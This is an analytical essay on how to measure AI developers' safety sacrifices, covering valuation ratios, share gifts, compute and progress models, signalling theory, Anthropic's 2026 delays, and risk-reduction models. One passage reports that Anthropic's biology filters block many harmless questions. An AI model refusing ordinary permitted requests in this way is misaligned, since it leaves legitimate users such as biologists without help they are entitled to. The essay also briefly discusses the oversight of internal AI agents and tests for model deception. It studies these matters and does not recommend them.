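A valuation covers the company's whole future, so dividing one year's safety spending by it mixes a flow with a stock. If Anthropic had spent all its revenue from the twelve months to September 2026 on safety, the total would have been about $35 billion, or 2.3% of its $1.5 trillion valuation. A critic can therefore make any realistic safety budget look negligible by measuring it against valuation.

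One fix is to compare annual safety spending with the annual return that investors require on the company's valuation. At an assumed rate of 10%, the required return on $1.5 trillion is $150 billion, and $600 million of safety spending is 0.4% of that.

The rate is a guess, but bond yields give a rough lower limit. Anthropic's junior debt seemed to be trading at a yield of around 8.5%, according to thezvi. Shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders because lenders get paid first. The safety share would be 0.47% at a rate of 8.5% and 0.27% at 15%.

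Another method gives the same answer by converting the annual spending to its present value. At a 10% discount rate, spending $600 million every year forever is worth $600 million ÷ 0.10, or $6 billion, today, which is 0.4% of the $1.5 trillion valuation. If the spending grows by 5% a year, it is worth $600 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $12 billion, and the share doubles to 0.8%. Investors are counting on enormous growth in Anthropic's profits, so assuming that its safety spending stays flat may be unfair to the company.

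Neither fix shows how much a developer can afford to spend on safety. The required return of $150 billion is more than four times Anthropic's revenue over those twelve months. Shareholders expect to receive most of that return through a rising share price, which the company can't use to pay researchers.

### An unstable base

These adjustments also leave the ratio as unstable as the valuation. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, including the new money (Anthropic 2025). By May 2026 its valuation was $965 billion, and in November it listed on the Nasdaq.

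| Date | Valuation | $600 million as a share of valuation | As a share of a year's required return at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.33% | 3.3% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 0.062% | 0.62% |
| 18 November 2026, offer price | $1.5 trillion | 0.040% | 0.40% |
| 19 November 2026, opening price | $2.0 trillion | 0.030% | 0.30% |

A fixed outlay lost four-fifths of its share between September and May, and more than nine-tenths by the morning of the listing.

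The ratio could also improve without any increase in safety spending. Truist, a bank, studied 32 of the biggest ever IPOs and found that more than half of the shares fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). If Anthropic's valuation fell by 50% and its safety spending stayed the same, its safety share of valuation would double.

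Private valuations also depend on investor sentiment. OpenAI sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in its autumn funding round but got $1.25 trillion, partly because investors had grown more worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Any given safety budget at OpenAI was therefore 12% larger as a share of valuation than it would have been at $1.4 trillion. The valuation was still 47% higher than in March, so a constant budget would have lost about a third of its share since then.

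### Gifts of shares

Valuation is a sound denominator when the numerator is also a stock rather than a flow, as it is when a company gives away its own shares. The share price then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so a gift of 5% of the shares is 5% of the company's valuation at any share price.

Under its revised prospectus, Anthropic is issuing 846,840,960 shares to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary, which will hold just under 5% of the fully diluted shares after the IPO, according to Mint. The shares were worth about $63 billion at the $74 price assumed in the prospectus, $70 billion at the $83 offer price, and $94 billion at the opening price of $111.50. At all three prices, the stake was just under 5% of fully diluted shares, though it would be about 6% of shares outstanding.

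The $63 billion is nearly four times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but this comparison again mixes a stock with a flow, this time making the numerator look huge. Anthropic spent no cash on the gift, because a company can create new shares at almost no cost to itself. The other shareholders bear the cost because they end up with a smaller fraction of the company.

Shareholders may not have borne even that cost yet. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the subsidiary, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, as a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. While the fund keeps the shares, a company that the shareholders own still controls them. The shareholders permanently lose value only when the fund gives shares away, or sells them and gives away the proceeds.

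The board may also add 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If Anthropic's value rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund's stake would go from 5% to 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its holding would be worth 2.1 times what it was before. But Sultan and Shah point out in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the board doesn't have to add anything, and that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund.

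Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whom AI has harmed. None of this is safety spending, because public benefit is a much wider category than safety. Anthropic says it keeps its AI safety and interpretability research inside the company because that research has commercial value as well as public benefit.

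According to thezvi's summary, Amodei included the 5% contribution in a list of Anthropic's costly decisions when he answered a critic. The gift may well be good evidence that the company is willing to give up wealth, but it would be wrong to add it to a safety budget.

Anthropic's seven founders have also personally pledged to give away 80% of their shares eventually. They held about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September, based on the individual holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $74 each, the pledged shares would be worth about $101 billion, or 7.5% of the fully diluted company. Mint describes the pledges as non-binding.

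Sultan and Shah report that roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, including those in the new fund. The fund and the founders' pledges account for about 12.5 percentage points, and shares that employees have pledged to charity presumably make up most of the rest. The 20% therefore combines shares held by a company-controlled subsidiary with promises by individuals, some of whom could change their minds.

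### What the OpenAI Foundation holds, pledges and spends

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, also has a very large stake in an AI developer, OpenAI, which it controls. In October 2025, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor 2025) valued that stake at about $130 billion. It also announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. It gave no deadline for spending the money. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor 2026) said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending towards the $25 billion.

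At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, and it had awarded about $41 million in grants that year. These figures come from its tax filing, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

| OpenAI Foundation | Amount | Share of holdings at end of 2025 |
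|---|---|---|
| Held at end of 2025 | $167 billion | 100% |
| Pledged to curing diseases and AI resilience, no deadline | $25 billion | 15% |
| Expected spending in the year from March 2026 | at least $1 billion | at least 0.6% |
| Granted in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |

The largest amount is about 4,000 times the smallest, and a headline could accurately use either. The 0.025% is a harsh measure because the OpenAI Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and didn't complete the deal that gave it the stake until late October. The planned $1 billion is a fairer measure. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on holdings of this size. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which isn't a private foundation, but the comparison gives some idea of how slowly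 it is starting to spend.

Much less of this money is for safety. The $1 billion covers four areas: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. AI resilience is split between children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. If the foundation divided the money equally at each step, model safety would get $83 million, or 0.05% of the holdings. The real division could be very different. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* reports that the foundation set aside $250 million in May 2026 to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and that neither the foundation nor Anthropic has published detailed plans for these philanthropic funds.

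The foundation's stake is also a weaker sign of sacrifice than a new gift of the same size. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created its for-profit business later, so the stake is arguably what the nonprofit kept when the company reorganised. Any safety grants the foundation makes to outside researchers are separate from what OpenAI spends on the safety of its own models.

### Measuring a decision by the change in valuation

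Another sound use of valuation is to estimate what a particular safety decision cost. If V₀ is what the company would have been worth without the decision and V₁ is its actual value, the cost to shareholders is V₀ − V₁. In principle this measures net cost, which no budget figure does.

If Anthropic's six-week training delay pushed every future profit back by six weeks, the company's value would fall by about 1.1%, assuming a required return of 10%. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $16 billion, or 27 times the invented developer's yearly safety spending. The true cost might be far lower, since the delay affects one model and the company can keep selling its existing ones. It could also be higher if rivals used the six weeks to win customers permanently.

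Nobody can observe V₀. Amodei told his critic that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thought the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the middle of this delay, more than five times the September figure. The valuation might have been higher still without the delay, so the increase doesn't show that the delay didn't lower it.

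Economists usually address this problem with an event study. They take the change in a company's share price just after an announcement and subtract the change they would expect from the whole market's movement that day. The difference is their estimate of the announcement's effect.

Anthropic's first day of trading shows how misleading it can be to attribute a change in share price to a safety commitment. Amodei promised that day to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as necessary, Hindustan Times reported, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price. But demand for the shares had been building for weeks, so the rise shouldn't be credited to the promise. Subtracting the market's movement wouldn't help much, because Anthropic's debut appears to have moved the market too. The Nasdaq index rose as much as 1.9% at the open, which NBC attributed to relief over the debut,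 according to The Tech Portal.

Other news was moving AI shares at the same time. Ya Libnan mentions worries about the debt that pays for data centres, a possible political crackdown after the US midterm elections, and Jensen Huang's sudden departure from Nvidia the week before. Prediction markets also implied that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had reduced its value by about 4%, according to thezvi. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $60 billion, nearly four times the estimated effect of the training delay.

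Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market. An announcement would then have to move them by about 6% to stand out clearly, so a safety decision could cost shareholders $80 billion and the loss would still be hard to tell apart from ordinary price movements. Averaging over many similar decisions would reduce the noise, but detecting a 1.1% effect would take about 30 of them. There is little share-price data so far, because Anthropic has been listed only since November and OpenAI has postponed its IPO.

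Two further problems would remain even with plenty of data. Share prices respond only to surprises, so a delay that investors already expected would seem to cost nothing on the day the company announced it. An announcement can also reveal bad news. If a developer holds back a model because it misbehaved in testing, the shares may fall because investors have learned the model is faulty, and the fall would then overstate what the company gave up by acting safely.

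## Which ratio shows what a developer gives up

Share prices are too noisy to show what one safety decision cost, so people use spending ratios instead. How well a ratio works depends on what it is meant to measure. Here, that is the developer's sacrifice, the share of what it values that it gives up by doing safety work. If V₀ is what the developer would have had without the safety work and V₁ is what it has with it, the sacrifice is (V₀ − V₁)/V₀. The numerator is the net cost, because V₁ includes whatever the safety work earns.

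"What it values" should cover only things any developer would want, such as profit, market share and a lead over rivals. A company that cares about safety for its own sake may be glad to pay for it. If that satisfaction counted as a gain, the most committed developer would seem to give up nothing.

### What a scarce chip is worth

Anthropic told prospective investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The opportunity cost of safety research depends on whether the company can replace what the safety researchers use. If they take 100 chips and the company can rent another 100, model development carries on and the opportunity cost is close to the rent. If no more chips are available to rent for months, the opportunity cost may be far higher.

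Anthropic's draft prospectus suggests that this happens. According to The Indian Express, the company expects the use of advanced AI to be limited more by the supply of compute than by customer demand. The accounts allow a rough estimate of the lost sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from paying customers and spent at most $2.38 billion on the compute that served them, so each dollar of that compute brought in at least $6.80. At that rate, the $180 million of safety compute in the earlier invented example could have earned about $1.2 billion. That $180 million is 1.1% of revenue, while the lost sales are 7% of the revenue the company could have had.

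That is probably too high, because the $6.80 is an average and Anthropic might have had to cut prices to sell that much more. The company also put about two and a half times as much compute into training, research and internal use as into serving paying customers, so it presumably thought another experiment was worth at least as much as another sale. The best alternative to a safety experiment may therefore be a capabilities experiment, which has no market price.

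Compute could also stop being scarce. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has to pay for about 80% of its future compute commitments whether or not it uses them. If demand fell short, some chips would sit idle, and the company could double safety's share of compute while giving up almost nothing.

### How much progress a diversion costs

For a developer in a race, the main loss is probably slower progress. A simple model, which Tadepalli takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes the rate of progress P depend on research labour L and research compute C:

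P ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If a developer moves a share c of its research compute and a share l of its labour from capabilities to safety, capabilities progress falls to (1 − l)^0.55 × (1 − c)^0.45 of its former rate.

| Moved to safety | Fall in the rate of progress | Progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of research compute | 2.7% | 10 days |
| 6% of labour | 3.3% | 12 days |
| 6% of both | 6% | 22 days |
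| 6% of research compute and 20% of labour | 14% | 51 days |
| A third of research compute | 17% | 61 days |
| A third of both | 33% | 122 days |

Anthropic would therefore lose about ten days of progress a year by using 6% of its research compute for safety. If a fifth of its researchers also worked on safety, which would be consistent with the 6%, it would lose about five times as much, so measuring only the share of compute can miss most of what a developer gives up.

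The exponents fit a guess by METR (2026), in an analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, that research and development as a whole would go twice as fast if researchers became around 3.5 times as productive. With compute unchanged, 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2, though a single guess is only weak support for an exponent.

The model also assumes that the exponents add up to one, so halving both inputs halves progress. It assumes that the people who move to safety are average researchers, but the loss would be larger if a company moved its best ones. It assumes that safety work doesn't help capabilities at all, which is often false. Finally, it treats labour and compute as separate inputs, although AI agents now do some of the labour and need compute to do it. Taking compute away from those agents would cut labour as well, so 2.7% may be too low.

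In the model, researchers can also make up for missing chips fairly easily. If substitution were half as easy (an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1), moving 6% of compute would still slow progress by about the same amount (2.8%), but moving 90% would slow it by 80% instead of 65%.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a rather different model, in which the time horizon grows half as fast if compute grows half as fast. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. In the paper's test on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon was roughly linear.

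If growth in compute is what counts, a developer that permanently gives 6% of its compute to safety falls behind once and then advances at its old pace. With compute tripling every year, it reaches each level of compute about three weeks late. A developer that gives up a third of its compute is about four and a half months late. In the first model, giving up 6% adds another ten days of delay every year, so after about two years the delay is longer than in this one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that American labs could give up a big share of their compute and lose less ground than most people would expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute.

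### Does the same percentage hurt everyone equally?

Critics who compare two developers' safety percentages usually assume that equal percentages mean equal sacrifices. Nineteenth-century economists examined that assumption in debates about income tax. John Stuart Mill held that a fair tax requires an equal sacrifice from everyone, and later writers, including Francis Edgeworth, distinguished three meanings of "equal". Let U(Y) be the value someone gets from an income Y, and let T be the tax.

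Equal absolute sacrifice means everyone loses the same amount of value, U(Y) − U(Y − T). Equal proportional sacrifice means everyone loses the same fraction of their value, [U(Y) − U(Y − T)] / U(Y). Equal marginal sacrifice means the last dollar of tax hurts everyone equally, so U′(Y − T), the value of one more dollar after tax, is the same for everyone.

A flat percentage tax t gives equal absolute sacrifice only if the value of income, U(Y), is logarithmic. For the loss U(Y) − U((1 − t)Y) to be the same at every income Y, its derivative with respect to Y must be zero, so U′(Y) = (1 − t)U′((1 − t)Y). Multiplying both sides by Y shows that income times the value of an extra dollar is the same before and after the tax. If that holds for every tax rate, Y × U′(Y) is constant, so U(Y) must be a constant times ln Y, plus another constant. A person with a tenth of the income then gets ten times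 as much value from an extra dollar.

Suppose two developers have $10 billion and $1 billion to spend, and together they have to provide $550 million for safety.

| Rule | How value depends on money | Large developer pays | Small developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal absolute sacrifice | Logarithmic | $500 million (5%) | $50 million (5%) |
| Equal absolute sacrifice | Every dollar worth the same | $275 million (2.8%) | $275 million (27.5%) |
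| Equal proportional sacrifice | Every dollar worth the same | $500 million (5%) | $50 million (5%) |
| Equal marginal sacrifice | Each extra dollar worth less | $550 million (5.5%) | Nothing |

The assumption that money has logarithmic value fits a person much better than a firm. A person's first thousand dollars buys food, while the last thousand might buy a nicer sofa. Shareholders get a dollar from each dollar of profit, however large the company, and most of them also own other shares. For money, then, the same percentage at two firms is better described as an equal proportional sacrifice. Even that description fails for a firm close to bankruptcy, because its survival may depend on its last few million dollars.

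Capability gains from compute are closer to logarithmic. If each step up in capability takes three times as much compute as the one before, then losing 5% of its compute sets a small developer back by the same fraction of a step as a large one. But the commercial value of a step depends on who else has taken it. A developer that is two years ahead could be delayed by a month without customers noticing, while one that is two weeks ahead could lose first place. If every developer gave up 5% of its compute, their relative positions would hardly change, so each would sacrifice much less than if it had acted alone.

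### Costs that a less committed developer would refuse

People often care about sacrifice because they take it as evidence of commitment. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when that kind of inference works. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. The degree can show ability even if the course taught nothing useful, but only if studying is easier for able people, so that less able people find it too much trouble.

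Let k be what a safety measure costs a developer, and R what it earns the developer in sales, recruits and reputation. A developer that cares only about money adopts the measure if R is at least k. A committed developer also puts some value v on the safety itself, so it adopts the measure if R + v is at least k. The two developers act differently only when k is more than R but no more than R + v. Suppose a measure costs $100 million and a committed developer values the safety at $40 million. If the measure earns $120 million, both kinds of developer adopt it. If it earns $80 million, only the committed one does, and if it earns $30 million, neither does.

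A large percentage can therefore be poor evidence of what a developer gives up. A developer that spends 20% of its research budget on making models follow instructions and refuse embarrassing requests may get all of the money back from customers. Another might spend 3% on finding out whether its models deceive their testers. Few customers would notice that work, so the 3% is probably better evidence of the developer's motives.

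In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to make safety something AI companies compete on. He also claims that the company has made commercial sacrifices for safety. Both can be true, but the more this competition rewards safety, the less a developer gives up by joining it. Those rewards include recruits, though Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's responsible practices to seem a good cultural fit. If so, rivals would overestimate how much such practices help with hiring.

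*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies signalling to AI. It describes four ways a signal can be costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, bear a sunk cost, which it can't recover, take on instalment costs, which continue into the future, or bear an upfront cost that later benefits reduce. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until another company had released a comparable product.

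Amodei gave more recent examples in his reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries. Amodei believes no other leading developer does this. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei lists were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't see.

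Competitors' behavior is the best available evidence of what a less committed developer would do. The biology filters probably go beyond that, because rivals that face similar legal risks chose looser ones. The ban on Chinese-controlled customers probably does too if Amodei is right that no rival has one, although it may have earned Anthropic some political goodwill. Neither measure would add much to a safety budget.

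### The delays of November 2026

Amodei announced two more sacrifices of this kind on 30 November in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The company had moved the start of pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that it did so to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

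The other measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company won't use the model for research that aims to make future models more capable. Mathur reports that security, alignment and safety researchers can use it once the company clears it for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* took the gap between his recommendation and his own company's rule as a sign of pressure from investors.

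Spending ratios leave out almost all of this, because the six weeks have no price and the company pays for most of its compute regardless of how it is used.

The progress model converts the delay into an equivalent share of research compute. If Anthropic's progress had stopped completely for six weeks, it would have lost 11.5% of a year's progress, the same loss as giving up 24% of its research compute for the year. Progress didn't stop, because researchers could still improve existing models and prepare the next one. If they lost half of the progress they would have made in those weeks, the delay was equivalent to giving up 12% of research compute for a year. If they lost a quarter, it was equivalent to 6%, the same share that Anthropic reported for safety in July.

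Delays also have a natural denominator, the developer's lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is 46% of its lead. He puts Chinese developers six to twelve months behind at most, so against them six weeks is 12% to 23% of the lead. The loss against them may be smaller because they learn from American models, and they have to wait longer to do so if the delay postpones a model's public release. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely.

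The progress lost during the 14-day wait depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one it replaces. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If a new model really doubled researchers' effective labour, progress would be 46% faster, and waiting 14 days to use it would lose 4.4 days of progress. A 60-day wait would lose 19 days and a 90-day wait 29. If the new model raised effective labour by only a quarter, the 14-day wait would lose 1.6 days.

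The smaller figure may well be closer. A 12-fold increase in labour would make progress almost four times as fast, but METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The comparison is rough, because researchers already had some help from AI before then. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition of a fourfold acceleration, under which the company would be just as happy with no AI assistance if all of its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post called even that very unlikely at Anthropic at the time.

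Short waits can add up if models arrive quickly. METR's report covers three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Three waits in those four months would have lost about 13 days under the doubling assumption and five under the more cautious one. According to thezvi, the prospectus treats using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan, so losing even a few days would slow work the company prizes. But a wait loses no time if Anthropic would have spent two weeks testing the new model before using it anyway.

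Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding back a release mostly reduces sales, because the company can still use the model in its own research, whereas the 14-day wait mostly slows progress.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that any of this was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when the company is ready to start. The essay also doesn't say that anyone will check which jobs use a new model during the 14 days, although the exemption depends on where the company draws the line between safety and capabilities work. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling, releasing Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its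 shares began trading.

The post also says this is the same delay of "more than a month" that Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus. If so, counting the two announcements as two sacrifices would be a mistake. The post acknowledges that the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay and were up about 10% when Reuters reported. Tech Trenches concludes that the market didn't see six weeks as a cost, but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The evidence is weaker still because investors had known about a delay since October and would already have priced it in.

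A stronger objection is that a company with no interest in safety might have waited too. A rival that stole the model's weights would gain the product of billions of dollars of training. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to fix thousands of flaws in its own systems, and its new restricted computing clusters also help protect its trade secrets. If a purely commercial developer would have waited four of the six weeks, only the other two are evidence of commitment to safety.

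The delay may also have brought in money. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends at least $1.4 billion every six weeks on compute for training, research and internal use. If a quarter of that compute had been meant for the new model and went to paying customers instead, it could have earned up to $2.3 billion at the average rate, although customers might not have wanted that much extra capacity. Those earnings would offset some of the $16 billion that shareholders would lose if every future profit arrived six weeks late.

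The six-week delay was probably a larger sacrifice than 6% of research compute. To be larger, it only had to prevent about a quarter of the progress Anthropic would otherwise have made in that time. How much of it shows commitment is less clear, because better security was in the company's interest. The 14-day wait is a better signal in one respect, because it delays the use of a finished model that the company has already paid for and has little obvious commercial purpose. But it is a much smaller sacrifice, and Anthropic could drop it without anyone outside noticing.

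### How the denominators compare

Among the ordinary spending ratios, safety's share of research and development expense comes closest to measuring what a developer gives up. A company that spends sensibly buys chips and hires researchers until an extra dollar spent on either would add the same amount of progress. In a model like the one above, each input's share of research spending then equals its exponent, so moving 10% of the spending to safety slows progress by about 10%.

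In the earlier MiniMax example, safety received 6% of the compute and 20% of the pay, which came to 9.5% of research spending. With exponents that match the company's spending, 0.75 for compute and 0.25 for labour, the safety programme would slow progress by 9.7%, close to its share of spending. With exponents of 0.45 and 0.55, it would slow progress by 14%. The gap could mean that the second pair of exponents doesn't suit MiniMax, or that researchers are so hard to hire that their pay understates what they are worth, in which case a share of spending understates what the developer gives up.

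The share S/(S+C) shows what a developer gives up better than the ratio S/C does, because the sacrifice should be measured against all the capabilities work the developer could have done, including with the resources it gave to safety. A developer that splits its research equally between safety and capabilities gives up half of that work, although its S/C is 100%.

The share of research compute and the share of researchers each measure only one input, so a reader needs both. The compute share is especially useful when a company can't buy more chips, since it doesn't depend on a price that understates the chips' value. A staff share counts moving a senior team leader the same as moving a new recruit, although moving the leader probably slows progress far more.

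Total compute is a suitable denominator for safeguards that run with the product. If every chip is busy, monitoring that uses a sixth of the compute for serving customers also reduces the developer's potential sales by a sixth. If chips are idle, the monitoring costs only the electricity. For safety research, a share of total compute understates the loss of progress, because the total includes chips that were serving customers rather than doing research.

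Lost sales should be divided by the developer's revenue plus those lost sales. This ratio would clearly show the effect of Anthropic's biology filters and its ban on Chinese-controlled customers if the company estimated the sales it loses to them. When the numerator is spending, revenue is a poor denominator for showing what a developer gives up, because revenue can grow without changing what the safety researchers' chips would otherwise have been used for. Operating cost is somewhat better, but it includes the cost of serving customers, which rises with sales.

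Profit before safety spending can work as the denominator for a mature company. By that measure, the company in the earlier example that spent $500 million on safety gave up 50% of its potential profit, assuming the safety work earned nothing. But an AI developer investing for the future cares more about later profits than this year's.

A company's valuation is in principle the best denominator, because it reflects those later profits, lost sales and lost leads. But it works only if the numerator is the fall in valuation that the safety work caused, which nobody can observe. If the numerator is a year's safety spending, valuation is the worst denominator for measuring what a developer gives up. A gift of shares has a clear cost as a percentage of valuation, but it takes no chips or researchers away from the next model.

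## Which ratio tracks risk reduction

The amount a developer spends on safety doesn't determine how much risk it removes. Heavy spending may remove very little, and Anthropic could have removed a lot of risk cheaply by correcting one setting in its security exercises. Every ratio so far has an input as its numerator, usually money, chips or people. To convert that input into risk removed, we would need to know how much risk there was to begin with and how much of it each dollar removes.

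Returns to safety spending almost certainly diminish. A sensible team does its most useful work first, so people learn more from the first test of a new model for dangerous abilities than from the fiftieth. The quality of the work also varies, so two teams with equal budgets can differ enormously in what they find. Danger grows with capability, and a budget that was ample for a chatbot may be far too small for a system that can break into computer networks.

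In a simple model, a developer's systems would be expected to cause harm D without any safety work, and every h dollars spent on safety halves the remaining harm. After the developer spends x dollars, the expected harm is D × 2^(−x/h).

Suppose a small developer spends 30% of a $1 billion budget on safety, and a large one spends 5% of $40 billion. The small developer's percentage is six times as high, but it spends $300 million, compared with the large developer's $2 billion. In the table, the small developer's D is 100 and its h is $500 million.

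| Large developer's systems | Small removes | Small leaves | Large removes | Large leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous, same h | 34 | 66 | 94 | 6 |
| Equally dangerous, h ten times as high | 34 | 66 | 24 | 76 |
| Ten times as dangerous, same h | 34 | 66 | 938 | 62 |
| Ten times as dangerous, h ten times as high | 34 | 66 | 242 | 758 |

The large developer removes more harm in three of the four cases. The small one removes more only when the systems are equally dangerous and the large developer spends its money much less effectively, perhaps because it has more products to protect or weaker researchers.

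The last case is probably the most realistic, since more capable systems are likely to be both more dangerous and harder to make safe. In that case, the large developer removes seven times as much harm as the small one but leaves more than eleven times as much. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know the remaining harm of 758, which can't be determined from either the 5% or the $2 billion.

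Ranking developers by how much harm their next $100 million would remove can give a different order from ranking them by how much their whole budget removes. In the first case, the next $100 million would remove 8.5 units of harm at the small developer and 0.8 at the large one, which has already done most of the useful work. In the last case, it would remove 8.5 units at the small developer and 10.4 at the large one.

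### A base for each kind of work

The model assumes that safety work protects only the developer that pays for it, but published research can protect every developer that uses it. The research costs the same to produce however many developers use it, so a $10 million method that five companies adopt can do about five times as much good as one that a single company keeps to itself. Its value depends on the quality of the work and the absolute sum spent, not on the size of the developer, and $2 billion would normally buy more than $300 million would.

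The amount of testing needed before release depends on how many models a developer trains and how much they differ from earlier ones. A slightly cheaper version of an existing model may need only the old tests, but someone has to design new tests for a model that can do something no earlier one could. Spending per major new model is therefore a better measure than spending as a share of revenue, provided the count includes models that the company uses internally and never sells.

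Misuse safeguards scale with customer use, so the natural denominator for spending on them is the number of conversations or the compute that serves those conversations. Oversight of a company's own AI agents scales with how much the agents do, which can grow much faster than sales.

Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce code, experiments and decisions faster than people can check them. Automation can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not tolerate.

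The base can change quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The prospectus gives a figure of 45 times for the third quarter. If both figures count code the same way, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and reviewers working the same hours would have had less than a fifth as much time for each line.

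Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. Looking back, the company found that this check would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That fraction is closer to a measure of risk removed than any budget share is, although many of the bugs presumably caused outages that did little harm. Chan and colleagues recommend similar retrospectives on how many AI-made errors get past reviewers. They would be especially worried if such errors became more common while a company also relied on AI for more of its high-stakes decisions.

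A single percentage is hard to set because the bases differ. The next table shows invented costs, on the assumption that each kind of work grows in proportion to its own base.

| Kind of work | This year | What changes | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |
| Testing before release | $60 million | From three new models to five | $100 million |
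| Misuse safeguards | $80 million | Customer use triples | $240 million |
| Oversight of internal agents | $60 million | Agents do ten times as much | $600 million |
| Total | $300 million | | $1,040 million |

If revenue triples along with customer use, a constant share of revenue provides $900 million, $140 million less than the developer needs. But if engineers also cut the cost of overseeing each agent by 80%, the developer needs only $560 million, and the same share provides $340 million too much. Savings of that size are plausible, given how much the cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell within a year.

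### Gordon and Loeb's 37%

A more direct approach divides safety spending by the harm it is meant to prevent. Gordon and Loeb (2002) did this in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* for a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list.

In their model, t is the chance that someone attacks, λ is the money the firm loses if the attack succeeds, and L = tλ. The vulnerability v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no extra security, so its expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

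[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. They then study two classes of breach function, in which α and β measure how well security spending works:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

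For both classes, with α above zero and β at least 1, the best z is less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

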